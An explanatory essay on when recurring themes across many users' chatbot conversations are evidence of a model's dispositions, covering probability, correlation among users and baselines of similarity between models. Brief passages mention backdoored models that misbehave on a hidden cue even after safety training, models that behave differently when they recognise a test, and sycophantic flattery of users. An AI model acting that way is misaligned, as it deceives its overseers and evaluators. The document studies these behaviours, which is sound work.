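# Cross-user convergence as evidence of a deployed AI model's dispositions

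## What does it mean to say that a deployed model has a disposition?

Cross-user convergence occurs when the same theme appears in many different users' conversations with one AI model. The theme may be a favourite word, a motif, a persona, a value, a way of acting or any other recognisable feature that recurs in the model's outputs. It sometimes comes from a disposition, which is a stable tendency of the model to produce the theme in a given kind of context. People who notice a recurring theme usually conclude that the model has such a disposition, but the theme can also come from the users themselves, from one user copying another, from people posting only the odd conversations, or from the product the provider has built around the model.

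In August 2026, ChatGPT users began posting that it swore at them. One woman got a recipe suggestion for "big ass kolaches", according to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays a Business Insider report. The timing points to the model, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced new default models on August 6. But the woman joked that the chatbot had picked up her own way of talking. The Russian journalist Вильтовский, in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing"), quotes one Reddit user who also felt that the chatbot was matching their style, and another who got profanity despite never having sworn in a chat. The users report the same behavior but disagree about its cause. What their reports show about the model depends on how its replies are produced.

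### How a model produces a reply

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to calculate how likely each possible token, or small piece of text, is to come next in a text. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they adjust them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of human writing. In fine-tuning, they continue with a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward signal, and training makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. The stages can have opposing effects. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) explains that people under stress swear a good deal in the text used for pre-training, and that reinforcement learning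 normally removes the habit from the model.

A deployed model's weights stay fixed until the provider ships a new version, and chatting with the model doesn't alter them. The context differs between users. It is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the system prompt (instructions the provider puts before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user), any saved memories or preferences, and the conversation so far. A model can therefore pick up a user's tone without any change to its weights. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a chat about a television series in which ChatGPT was the first to use the f-word, though the user had already written "God damn". The article also cites OpenAI's published rules for its models, which make avoiding profanity a default that cues in the conversation can override.

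The model samples each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026) compares this to rolling weighted dice. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible words, and at temperature 1 one is four times as likely as the other. The likelier word then comes up 80% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the ratio is squared to 16 to 1, and that word comes up about 94% of the time. Each sampled token joins the context for the next one, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

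Identical requests can get different replies, though the replies are often similar. Mikah Sargent, host of the programme described by TWiT.tv, opened five fresh chats with personalisation off and asked in each for a short text cancelling dinner with a friend. Three replies contained "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two matched each other word for word. Sargent then added some details and two writing samples in a more clipped style. Three new replies adopted the shorthand, and again two were identical. The added context changed the wording considerably without any retraining, but replies within each context still resembled one another. TWiT.tv acknowledges that five chats are too few to show why.

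### A probability with a condition attached

A disposition can now have an exact meaning. It is a conditional probability:

P(theme | context, model)

A model's disposition towards a theme is the chance that its response contains that theme in a given kind of context. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for a single prompt and calls it the elicitation probability. Each output either shows the behaviour or does not, but the probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A researcher can estimate it by sampling the same prompt many times and calculating the share of outputs that show the behaviour. The probability for a kind of context is the average over the prompts that belong to it. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models take a misaligned path when one is open to them, scores a model similarly, by the proportion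 of scenarios in a stated context that end in a misaligned action.

Two models can produce a theme equally often on average and still behave very differently. One might produce it in 1 of every 1,000 responses whatever the prompt, while another might produce it every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never elsewhere. The theme's prevalence, the share of all responses that contain it, is the same for both. But people using the first model would report the theme from all sorts of conversations and seldom be able to reproduce it, while a few people using the second could reproduce it at will and the rest would never see it. Jones and colleagues find that the risk of a bad output often sits in the few prompts most likely to elicit one, which is closer to the second case.

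Data on profanity show how much the condition matters when describing a disposition. According to TechSpot, the analysis firm Vals searched the transcripts of 102 models for a short list of swear words. It found none in those of 88 models, while MiMo V2.6 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, swore in more than 8% of its transcripts. Almost all the swearing was in the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Runs with profanity succeeded 12% of the time, against 39% for all runs. "This model swears in its working on problems that it fails to solve" is therefore a better summary of such data than "this model swears", and it gives little reason to expect profanity when the model writes a recipe.

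A model's stylistic habits can also depend on context. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint about epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a writer makes a plain statement and immediately replaces it with a grander one. The preprint finds early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others. If we measured a single rate across all genres, the overuse and underuse would partly cancel out.

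*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects to single scores for a related reason, which is that the score changes with the mix of situations in the test. It defines propensity as a systematic tendency to produce particular behaviours, as distinct from capability, which is what a model can do. Its method estimates a model's position on a scale such as risk aversion from one set of tasks, then checks whether the estimate predicts behaviour on other tasks. The estimates did so across six families of models. This seems a fair test of whether a tendency is stable, as the definition of a disposition requires, because a rate that holds only for the prompts used to measure it mostly reflects those prompts.

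The model also needs to be specified carefully. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, its coding tool Codex kept using the July versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names. Two people comparing their experiences with "GPT-5.6" that month may have been using different models.

*EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models' behaviour fits stated values, gives one estimate of how much behaviour depends on the model and how much on the context. It crossed five models with five prompts, one neutral and the others asking for a persona (utilitarian, taoist, empathetic or corporate), and scored all 25 combinations. The persona prompt explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model the other 21%. The model's share is substantial given that four of the five prompts asked for a persona. The split depends on the choice of personas, and milder prompts would presumably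 have left the models a larger share.

### Outputs, users' habits and inner states

On this definition, a single profane reply does not establish a disposition, since any reply with a probability above zero appears eventually. To separate the model's disposition from a user's habit, we can compare the probability of profanity when the user swears with the probability when the user does not. If the first is high and the second is close to zero, the model has a disposition to mirror the user. How often profanity appeared across all users would then depend mainly on how many of them swear. The Reddit users who contradicted each other in August could all have been right if ChatGPT's new default models mirrored strongly and also occasionally swore unprompted.

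Saying that a model has a disposition in this sense also implies nothing about whether it has inner experience, and the 8% figure would be the same either way. Connor Frank, who wrote the Vals report, says that models "swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves", but his working theory explains this without assuming that they feel frustrated. He suggests that because developers now train models on harder tasks, the models reach more dead ends, where they reproduce language that frustrated people once wrote.

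*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a system's outputs do not settle whether it has a disposition. The paper takes a disposition to be whatever organises a system's behaviour and returns it to appropriate conduct after a disturbance, so two systems could give the same answers throughout a test while only one of them had it. The paper points to backdoored models, which misbehave only on a hidden cue and which kept doing so after safety training. The conditional probability can describe a backdoor, since the probability of misbehaviour is close to 1 with the cue and close to 0 without it, but someone who does not know the cue is unlikely to sample the right context. Transcripts support claims about the kinds of context they contain, and a model may behave differently in others.

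### Why one transcript says little

If a theme occurs in 1 response in 1,000, whatever the prompt, someone who reads 200 responses has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and less than a 2% chance of seeing it more than once. Most users will never see it, and most of those who do will take it for a fluke. Not seeing it is also weak evidence, because by the usual 95% standard, 200 responses without the theme are compatible with any rate up to about 1.5%, fifteen times the true rate. But in a million responses the theme appears about 1,000 times, give or take 60, so a rise to 1 in 800 would be easy to detect.

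When prompts differ, the chance that the behavior occurs at least once in n responses is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is one prompt's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and it can be large even when every p is tiny.

A thousand users can report the same theme even if the model very rarely produces it. OpenAI has more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them received one response, a theme with a probability of one in a million would appear to about a thousand people, and some of them would soon find each other online. Even if all their reports were accurate, they would show only that the probability is above zero.

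### Recognising a theme that has no fixed wording

Anyone with the transcripts can count a swear word by searching for it. A mystical motif or a recurring persona may be worded differently each time, so analysts use embeddings to find them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For example, "I can't make dinner" and "I have to cancel tonight" would have neighbouring embeddings even though they share only one word. A group of texts whose embeddings lie close together is called a cluster.

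*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk, which forms clusters with a standard procedure called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k. The program places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. The boundaries between clusters therefore depend partly on the analyst's choice of k. With a small k, dream interpretation and talk of machine consciousness may fall into one cluster, while a larger k may separate them. A cluster shows that its texts are similar, but not what caused the similarity.

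### Evidence from before and after release

Developers test models before release, but the tests don't settle such questions. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) points out that evaluations depend on knowing in advance what to look for, and few developers would think to test whether a model swears about pastries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) adds that test prompts are a distorted sample of real use, because developers pick them for being difficult or likely to cause failures, and that models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Tests are also small compared with real use. Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of prompts, against billions of queries a day in deployment. If a theme appears in 1 in 1,000 responses to ordinary prompts, a test of 1,000 such prompts, sampled once each,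 has a 37% chance of missing it.

Deployment supplies the missing contexts, and the evidence from it reaches people in two forms. The first is public reports, which anyone can read but which come from an unknown total number of chats. TechRadar's article, for example, relies on one editor's chat, some colleagues who had noticed the same thing, and two Reddit threads from a quick search. Nobody can say how many chats in those days contained no profanity, so the rate can't be calculated. Readers also rarely learn the system prompt, what the chatbot had stored about the user, or which version answered.

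The provider's transcripts do show the total number of conversations, but they are private. Tamkin and colleagues explain that users confide personal and business matters to these systems, and that competitors could learn about a provider's customers from usage data. Even for researchers with access, the total covers only part of the traffic. Williams and colleagues, working inside OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations, left out temporary chats, business accounts and users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. Some collections of conversations are public, but their users are unusual. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat has many requests for image-generation prompts and that LMSYS-1M-Chat has more conversations in which people probe what the model can do.

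Public reports can prompt a provider to look at its own data. For example, complaints about ChatGPT's manner led OpenAI to count the model's mentions of goblins (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Jordan News reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the swearing.

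## When does agreement among users count as evidence about the model?

Philosophers are familiar with the inference from a shared theme to a single source. Hans Reichenbach's example in *The Direction of Time* (1956) is two lamps in a room that go out at once. We check the fuse, because two bulbs seldom burn out in the same second. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes the accompanying rule: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause".

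The exact version of the rule concerns correlation. Let A be the event that one user gets the theme and B the event that another user does, and suppose that A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains that either one event then causes the other or some earlier factor C causes both. If C causes both, it must also "screen off" A from B, which means that once we know whether C holds, learning that A occurred gives us no further reason to expect B.

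The same entry works through Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady each fall ill with probability 17%. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3% because they eat at the same restaurants. Their food is tainted on 10% of nights, which raises each actor's chance of illness from 10% to 80%. When both are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is about 88%. In the other 12% of cases their illnesses coincided by chance, so a known common cause doesn't account for every coincidence. Reichenbach's principle implies only that some cause exists, which need not be the model.

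### Seven explanations of a shared theme

| Explanation | What we should expect to see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The model has a disposition towards the theme | The theme begins with one version of the model and reaches users who have nothing else in common |
| A system prompt or product feature supplies the theme | The theme appears in one product and vanishes when developers call the same model directly |
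| Users make similar requests | The theme keeps to one kind of task, and other companies' models produce it there too |
| Users share a culture | The theme follows a language, country or subculture, and users write it before the model does |
| The theme spreads from user to user | Later reports closely resemble earlier ones, and many users have seen a post or copied a prompt |
| People report selectively | The theme is common in posts and rare in a random sample of conversations |
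| Observers read a pattern into noise | The theme disappears when someone defines it in advance and counts again |

Several of these can be true together. Chatbots that receive an open-ended request for a story often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, show that this pattern extends well beyond Claude, though someone who used only Claude might take it for a quirk of that model. According to *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Man Elias Thorne*, a news report on their study, they used five prompts to sample 20,000 stories from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The same 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker", appeared in more than 88% of the stories, with little difference between models. Each of these models does have a disposition to write such stories,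 since the conditional probability is high. But the agreement among Claude's users is no evidence that Claude differs from the other models.

The rarity of a theme in human writing is not a good guide here either. Hamilton and Mimno point out that the name Elias is uncommon in literature and on the web. Even in the later training stages of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model, only about 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. A reader who judged by ordinary fiction would be astonished that two strangers both got Elias, but this is close to the normal result for current models.

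The effects of users' shared culture and of ideas spreading among them are hard to separate from the model's effects because users and the model influence each other. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 737,083 hours of conversation from podcasts and found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted speech after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants took up a bot's words after a brief chat with it. So an analyst who finds a word in users' own messages can't conclude that it came from them, because they may have learned it from the model, which then repeats it to them.

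Users can report selectively without being dishonest. The Chinese social network Weibo runs a chatbot called Comment Robert that replies to users' posts unprompted, and its comments range from heartwarming to harsh. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) describes a "Robert Victims Alliance" of more than 390,000 members who share screenshots of their exchanges with it. Every screenshot could be genuine, but a group with that name presumably attracts the harsh replies, and someone who read only its posts would get a poor estimate of how often Robert's comments are kind.

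### Independence, given the model

Agreement among many people is convincing when each could have been wrong independently of the others. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if every voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

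The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes may not be independent even if the voters don't influence one another. Voters who never meet may still have read the same misleading evidence or think in the same language, and they then tend to be wrong together. The usual fix is to require that votes be independent given their common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independent opinion and argue that the right one depends on the network of causes behind the opinions. So "independent users" has no definite meaning until we say which causes we hold fixed.

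Users' results are correlated because a model with the disposition makes every user more likely to see the theme, and this correlation is what makes their agreement evidence about the model. But once we suppose that the model has the disposition, one user's result must not change the probability of another's, and the same must hold once we suppose that it doesn't. Two strangers who each ask for help with their own spreadsheet probably satisfy this condition, but two people who paste in the same prompt from a forum don't.

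Agreement among users is harder to interpret when they all share a system prompt. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses a close analogue. Condorcet's model assumes that the defendant's actual guilt or innocence is the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, though, the jurors react to one shared body of evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't correct the error. Likewise, if everyone uses a product with the same hidden instructions, a million users can firmly establish how the model behaves under those instructions, but not how it behaves without them.

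The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it highly probable, because liars could tell many different stories and would be unlikely to pick the same one. He thought this worked only if each report had some credibility of its own, which Laurence BonJour denied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out Erik Olsson's proof that, on the standard definitions, Lewis was right. If no single report changes the probability of the claim, and the reports are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim, then all of them together don't change it either. The proof applies to the Elias stories. Since one such story from Claude is no reason to think that Claude is more prone to them than Gemini, even ten thousand of them are no reason to think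 so.

Strange themes deserve more weight, within limits. The chapter *Testimony* (2003) in Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's book on Bayesian epistemology analyses "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses earns more confidence than a plausible one would, because independent errors are unlikely to produce the same implausible story. Precision has a similar effect. In an example from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2004), witnesses try to locate a corpse in Tokyo, and agreement on a small area is stronger evidence than a partial overlap between two large ones. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that the impossibility proofs don't apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. If four users report a mystical persona that gave all of them the same unusual name, the name is strong evidence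 of a common source. That source could still be a prompt that all four had copied, and people are especially likely to share odd prompts.

### A worked example

Suppose a theme appears for 2% of users if the model has a certain disposition and for 0.2% if it doesn't. An analyst picks 50 unconnected users and finds the theme in the conversations of four. How strong is this evidence that the model has the disposition?

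The answer is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the model has the disposition divided by their probability if it hasn't. Each of the four hits contributes a factor of 0.02/0.002 = 10. Each of the 46 users without the theme contributes 0.98/0.998, or about 0.982. The number of ways to choose four users out of 50 is the same on both sides and cancels:

(0.02 / 0.002)⁴ × (0.98 / 0.998)⁴⁶ ≈ 10,000 × 0.433 ≈ 4,300

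We multiply the prior odds by the ratio to get the posterior odds, then convert those to a probability. Someone who initially gave the disposition a 1 in 1,000 chance should now put it at about 81%.

Suppose instead that the four users had all copied one prompt from a forum. If that prompt produced the theme for one of them, it would very likely produce it for the other three, whether or not the model had any wider tendency. Those three hits would add almost no evidence, so the four users count as one. That leaves 47 independent units with a single hit, and the ratio is 10 × 0.433 ≈ 4.3. The same sceptic's probability would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%. The four hits are worth slightly more than one, because the model samples its replies and the prompt might have failed for some users, but copying still reduces the ratio by a factor close to a thousand.

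The ratio also depends heavily on how often models without the disposition are assumed to produce the theme. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.2%, the original four independent hits would give a ratio of only about 10. A wrong guess about the rate can distort the ratio as much as hidden copying can, so analysts need measured baselines of similarity.

Even the full ratio of 4,300 only compares the hypothesis that something raises the rate to 2% with the hypothesis that nothing does. A product feature that showed the theme to 2% of users would make four hits exactly as likely as a disposition of the model would, so the ratio between those two explanations is 1.

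### How many independent users is a crowd worth?

Most groups of users fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. We can measure where with ρ (rho), the correlation between two users' results once the facts about the model are fixed. It is 0 when one user's hit doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when everyone in the group gets the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) deals with the parallel problem of many texts by the same person. There, ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between people rather than within one person's texts.

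For a theme with rate p, one user's hit raises the probability of a hit for another user in the group from p to p + ρ(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between their hits. If p is 2% and ρ is 0.1, the probability rises to nearly 12%. For a rare theme, even a correlation of 0.1 means a good deal of hidden connection.

If every pair among n users has correlation ρ, the group is worth this many independent users:

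effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the effective n, which is the number of independent results whose observed share would have the same variance as that of n correlated results. If n yes-or-no results are independent and each has probability p of being yes, the variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of ρ between results adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

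With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 100 users provide as much evidence as 100/10.9, or about 9, independent users. Increasing the number to 1,000 raises this only to 9.9, and no number of users can provide more than 1/ρ, which here is 10. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found this limit in practice. When models rated the same item ten times, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on one benchmark. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

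Correlation reduces the effective sample size less when users correlate only within small groups, such as members of the same forum. The group size then replaces n in the denominator, so 100 users in 20 unconnected groups of five, with the same ρ of 0.1, count as about 71 independent users. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, for example, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The 2,400 answers had a correlation of 0.258 within a prompt, so they counted as 407 independent answers. Posts by AI agents need the same correction. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, with PTT, a forum for people. The standard error of its main comparison grows from 0.221 to 0.358 once the analysis allows for replies that share an account or a thread.

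Sometimes the correction is negligible. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to a prompt of their own, hardly anyone reuses another person's prompt. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that allowing for correlation within prompts leaves the variance there practically unchanged. Users who bring their own problems may therefore be close to the ideal sample. Users who arrive from the same viral post are very far from it, and public reports come disproportionately from people who read such posts. Outsiders can rarely estimate ρ for these reports.

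Putting the effective n straight into a likelihood ratio like the one above is a first-order heuristic, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), because the formula matches only the variance of the data and not their whole distribution. A beta-binomial model is sounder because it gives each group of related prompts its own rate and lets those rates vary around an average. The paper's example is Anthropic's test of Claude 2 on 328 prompts, of which exactly four led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. For one of those four, the safeguards failed in about half of the sampled responses, so the count of prompts doesn't give the rate per response, which is the rate that users experience.

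### Counts without a denominator

A coincidence might affect 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users, and a real disposition might affect 10,000. The public sees only the cases that people post, so it may not be able to tell the two apart. If 10% of the affected users post about the coincidence because it is funny, but only 1% post about the disposition because it is dull, both produce 100 posts.

Public reports differ most from the worked example in how users are selected. In the example, the analyst chose 50 users before looking, so the 46 without the theme counted too. Someone who comes across four posts doesn't know how many users didn't encounter the theme. At least four such posts would almost certainly appear somewhere whether or not the model had the disposition, so the likelihood ratio for "at least four people have posted this" is close to 1, even if all four are honest.

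A model's share of conversations can mislead for the same reason. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 4,761 conversations from 19 people whose chats with a bot had gone badly wrong, with signs of delusional thinking. GPT-4o was the model in 81% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 11.8%. To interpret the 81%, we need to know what share of all their chats comparable users had with GPT-4o in those months. If that share was also 81%, the figure would only reflect the model's popularity. A share of 40% would make the 81% a real excess, though we would still have to ask whether people in that state preferred GPT-4o for some other reason.

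### Searching many themes and reporting one

People notice whatever stands out, such as lighthouse keepers, rather than something they decided in advance to look for. Given enough candidates, something always will stand out. Grimmett (1998), in *What a coincidence!*, describes the controversy over the "Bible code", whose supporters found apparent predictions in the Hebrew text of the Old Testament, including the 1995 murder of Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin. Critics agreed that the patterns were there, but replied that anyone who studies a large book in this way will find similar ones.

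The worked example shows how large the effect can be. If the analyst names a single theme beforehand and its true rate is 0.2%, the chance of four or more hits among 50 users is about 1 in 290,000. But users could notice any word, name, phrase or image. If there are 100,000 possible themes, all at that rate and unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one reaches four hits is 29%. With a million possible themes, it is 97%. A theme that reaches four hits this way will look as remarkable to the users who find it as a real disposition would.

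The textbook correction is to demand stronger evidence in proportion to the number of themes searched. That works for an analyst whose program tests a fixed list of clusters, but nobody knows how many themes a crowd might have noticed. It is more practical to use the first set of conversations only to choose the theme, write down what counts as an instance, and then count instances in conversations that weren't used to choose it. The search then no longer distorts the result, because there is only one theme to test. In 500 fresh and independent conversations, our example would produce about ten instances if the disposition were real and about one if it weren't. An analyst who required at least five would recognise the real disposition 97% of the time and accept a fluke about 0.4% of the time.

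Fixing the definition beforehand also guards against loose matching, in which "a lighthouse" comes to include a lamp, then a beacon, then anything that glows. But fresh data can't remove a bias that both sets share. If the second set comes from the same forum as the first, it will contain the copied prompts too.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Each additional report of the same kind adds less evidence, so it usually helps to look for an observation for which the explanations predict different results. Four such observations are particularly useful.

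Agreement among users is stronger evidence about the model when it begins suddenly with a new model's release, because users' culture and requests seldom change overnight, whereas a model can. Gradual growth is weaker evidence, since two things can rise together without sharing a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on common causes gives the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries. Complaints about a chatbot can likewise grow simply because its user base does. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* relies on a sudden onset, in April 2025, as evidence about the mystical "spiral personas" of GPT-4o. But a provider may change its behaviour rules or system prompt on the same day as the model. In *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться* ("ChatGPT suddenly started swearing"), Ганиев (2026) considers new rules a possible cause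 of the profanity that came with ChatGPT's new default models in August 2026. News of a release also makes people watch for oddities and post them.

When the same behavior appears in unrelated tasks, that is good evidence that similar requests did not cause it, and often that a product feature did not either. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in titles?"), from the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, traces a clear case, gambling advertisements in the output of OpenAI's models. In late January 2026 developers using GPT-5.3 with very long contexts found Chinese betting slogans in messages and code from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In February a developer who called another OpenAI model directly, with a clean system prompt and web search off, got the slogans instead of a tool call. By mid-August they were appearing in the automatic titles of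 ordinary users' chats. Coding, tool calls and chat titles have little in common except the company's models, and no single product's instructions or search results could explain all three. OpenAI's support staff had acknowledged the problem on July 25 and said they expected a future model update to solve it.

The same episode includes an informal version of another test, which is whether the behavior is absent in other models. One developer suspected that hackers had got into the reseller through which he reached GPT. According to ifanr, other forum members congratulated him, since the advertisements proved that he was getting the genuine model. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar test by users who suspected flattery, some of whom found Claude or Gemini critical of the same prompts that ChatGPT had praised. This comparison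 is informative because the prompts are the same, so differences in the answers can't come from differences in the requests. *Who Gets Named* points out that when every model answers every prompt, the correlation within prompts becomes an advantage, because it makes comparisons between models more precise. Replay makes this kind of comparison on a large scale by giving the openings of real conversations to another model.

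If other models show the theme, the conclusion is less clear. They may all have the disposition, as with Elias. Models from several companies also don't amount to several independent checks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the same 1,000 items and found a mean correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. On a forum of AI agents, even the number of models may be unknown. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* found self-descriptions for 230 Moltbook accounts, and only eight named the underlying model, so many agents that agree there could all be running the same model.

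The last test is to reword the prompt. A theme that depends on one copied text should weaken when people ask for the same thing in their own words, while a broad disposition should persist. The test works best if those people haven't seen the original posts and their versions differ by more than a few synonyms, since close paraphrases behave almost like a single prompt and inflate the count of successes. A theme that fails this test may still be a disposition, because the model does produce it in response to that text. But the disposition is narrow, and the number of people who have seen it mostly reflects how widely the prompt was shared.

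## How similar would the answers be if nothing unusual were going on?

Two strangers who ask chatbots to describe the same phone case will get similar replies whatever models they use, because both replies will describe the same object in the same language, at roughly the same length and in the same polite tone. To tell whether a model adds to this similarity, an analyst needs a baseline, which is how similar such replies usually are. Much of the dispute over the best-known study of similarity between models is about the choice of baseline.

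### Cosine similarity

Analysts usually compare embeddings. If we treat two embeddings a and b as arrows from the same point, their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

We get a · b by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. For the embeddings (1, 0) and (4, 3), a · b is 4 and the lengths are 1 and 5, so the similarity is 0.8. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

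Intra-model similarity is the average cosine similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt, and inter-model similarity is the average between different models' responses to that prompt. A model with a habit that other models don't share should have high intra-model similarity and lower inter-model similarity. If both are high, a user who switches to another provider will get much the same answer.

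### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar a model's responses were to each other and to other models' responses on 100 open-ended queries from WildChat, such as requests for a motto or a birthday message. Each of 25 models answered every query 50 times at temperature 1. Randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity among a model's own responses to a query exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-query pairs. Similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

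Users don't have to type the same words to get similar answers. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each of 30 queries, and 42 models answered all the versions. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to the original query and those to a paraphrase.

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 responses in two dimensions and saw just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also took the 50 most similar responses to each query. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own style. Jiang and colleagues concluded that different models independently converge on similar ideas. The paper won a Best Paper Award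 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Allen School, 2026).

### One dominant metaphor with a long tail

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used time and eleven other topics, all chosen before they collected any data, and sampled 50 responses per model and topic, 9,000 in all. They also reanalysed responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models.

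Schaeffer and colleagues first questioned the plot. It shows only the two directions in which the embeddings vary most, as found by principal component analysis. Those two directions held between 25% and 41% of the variance in the new data, and only about 18% in the original paper's responses. Reaching 90% in the new data took 60 to 110 directions, so responses that lie side by side on the plot can be far apart in the directions it leaves out. When they ran clustering programs on embeddings with many more dimensions, the programs nearly always found more than two clusters, and one method found between 22 and 41 per topic. Very coarse settings could still produce two, so the exact number means little, as with the choice of k in k-means.

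A more direct test is to read the metaphors. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled what each of the 750 new responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some responses offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Another 33 comparisons, including fire and a glacier, were less common. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original paper's responses, and weaving of any kind in only 3.3%.

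So there was no important second cluster, but the agreement on rivers was real and may be stronger than the 80.5% suggests. Five of the 15 models account for most of the tail, because they often gave several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, 85.1% used the river.

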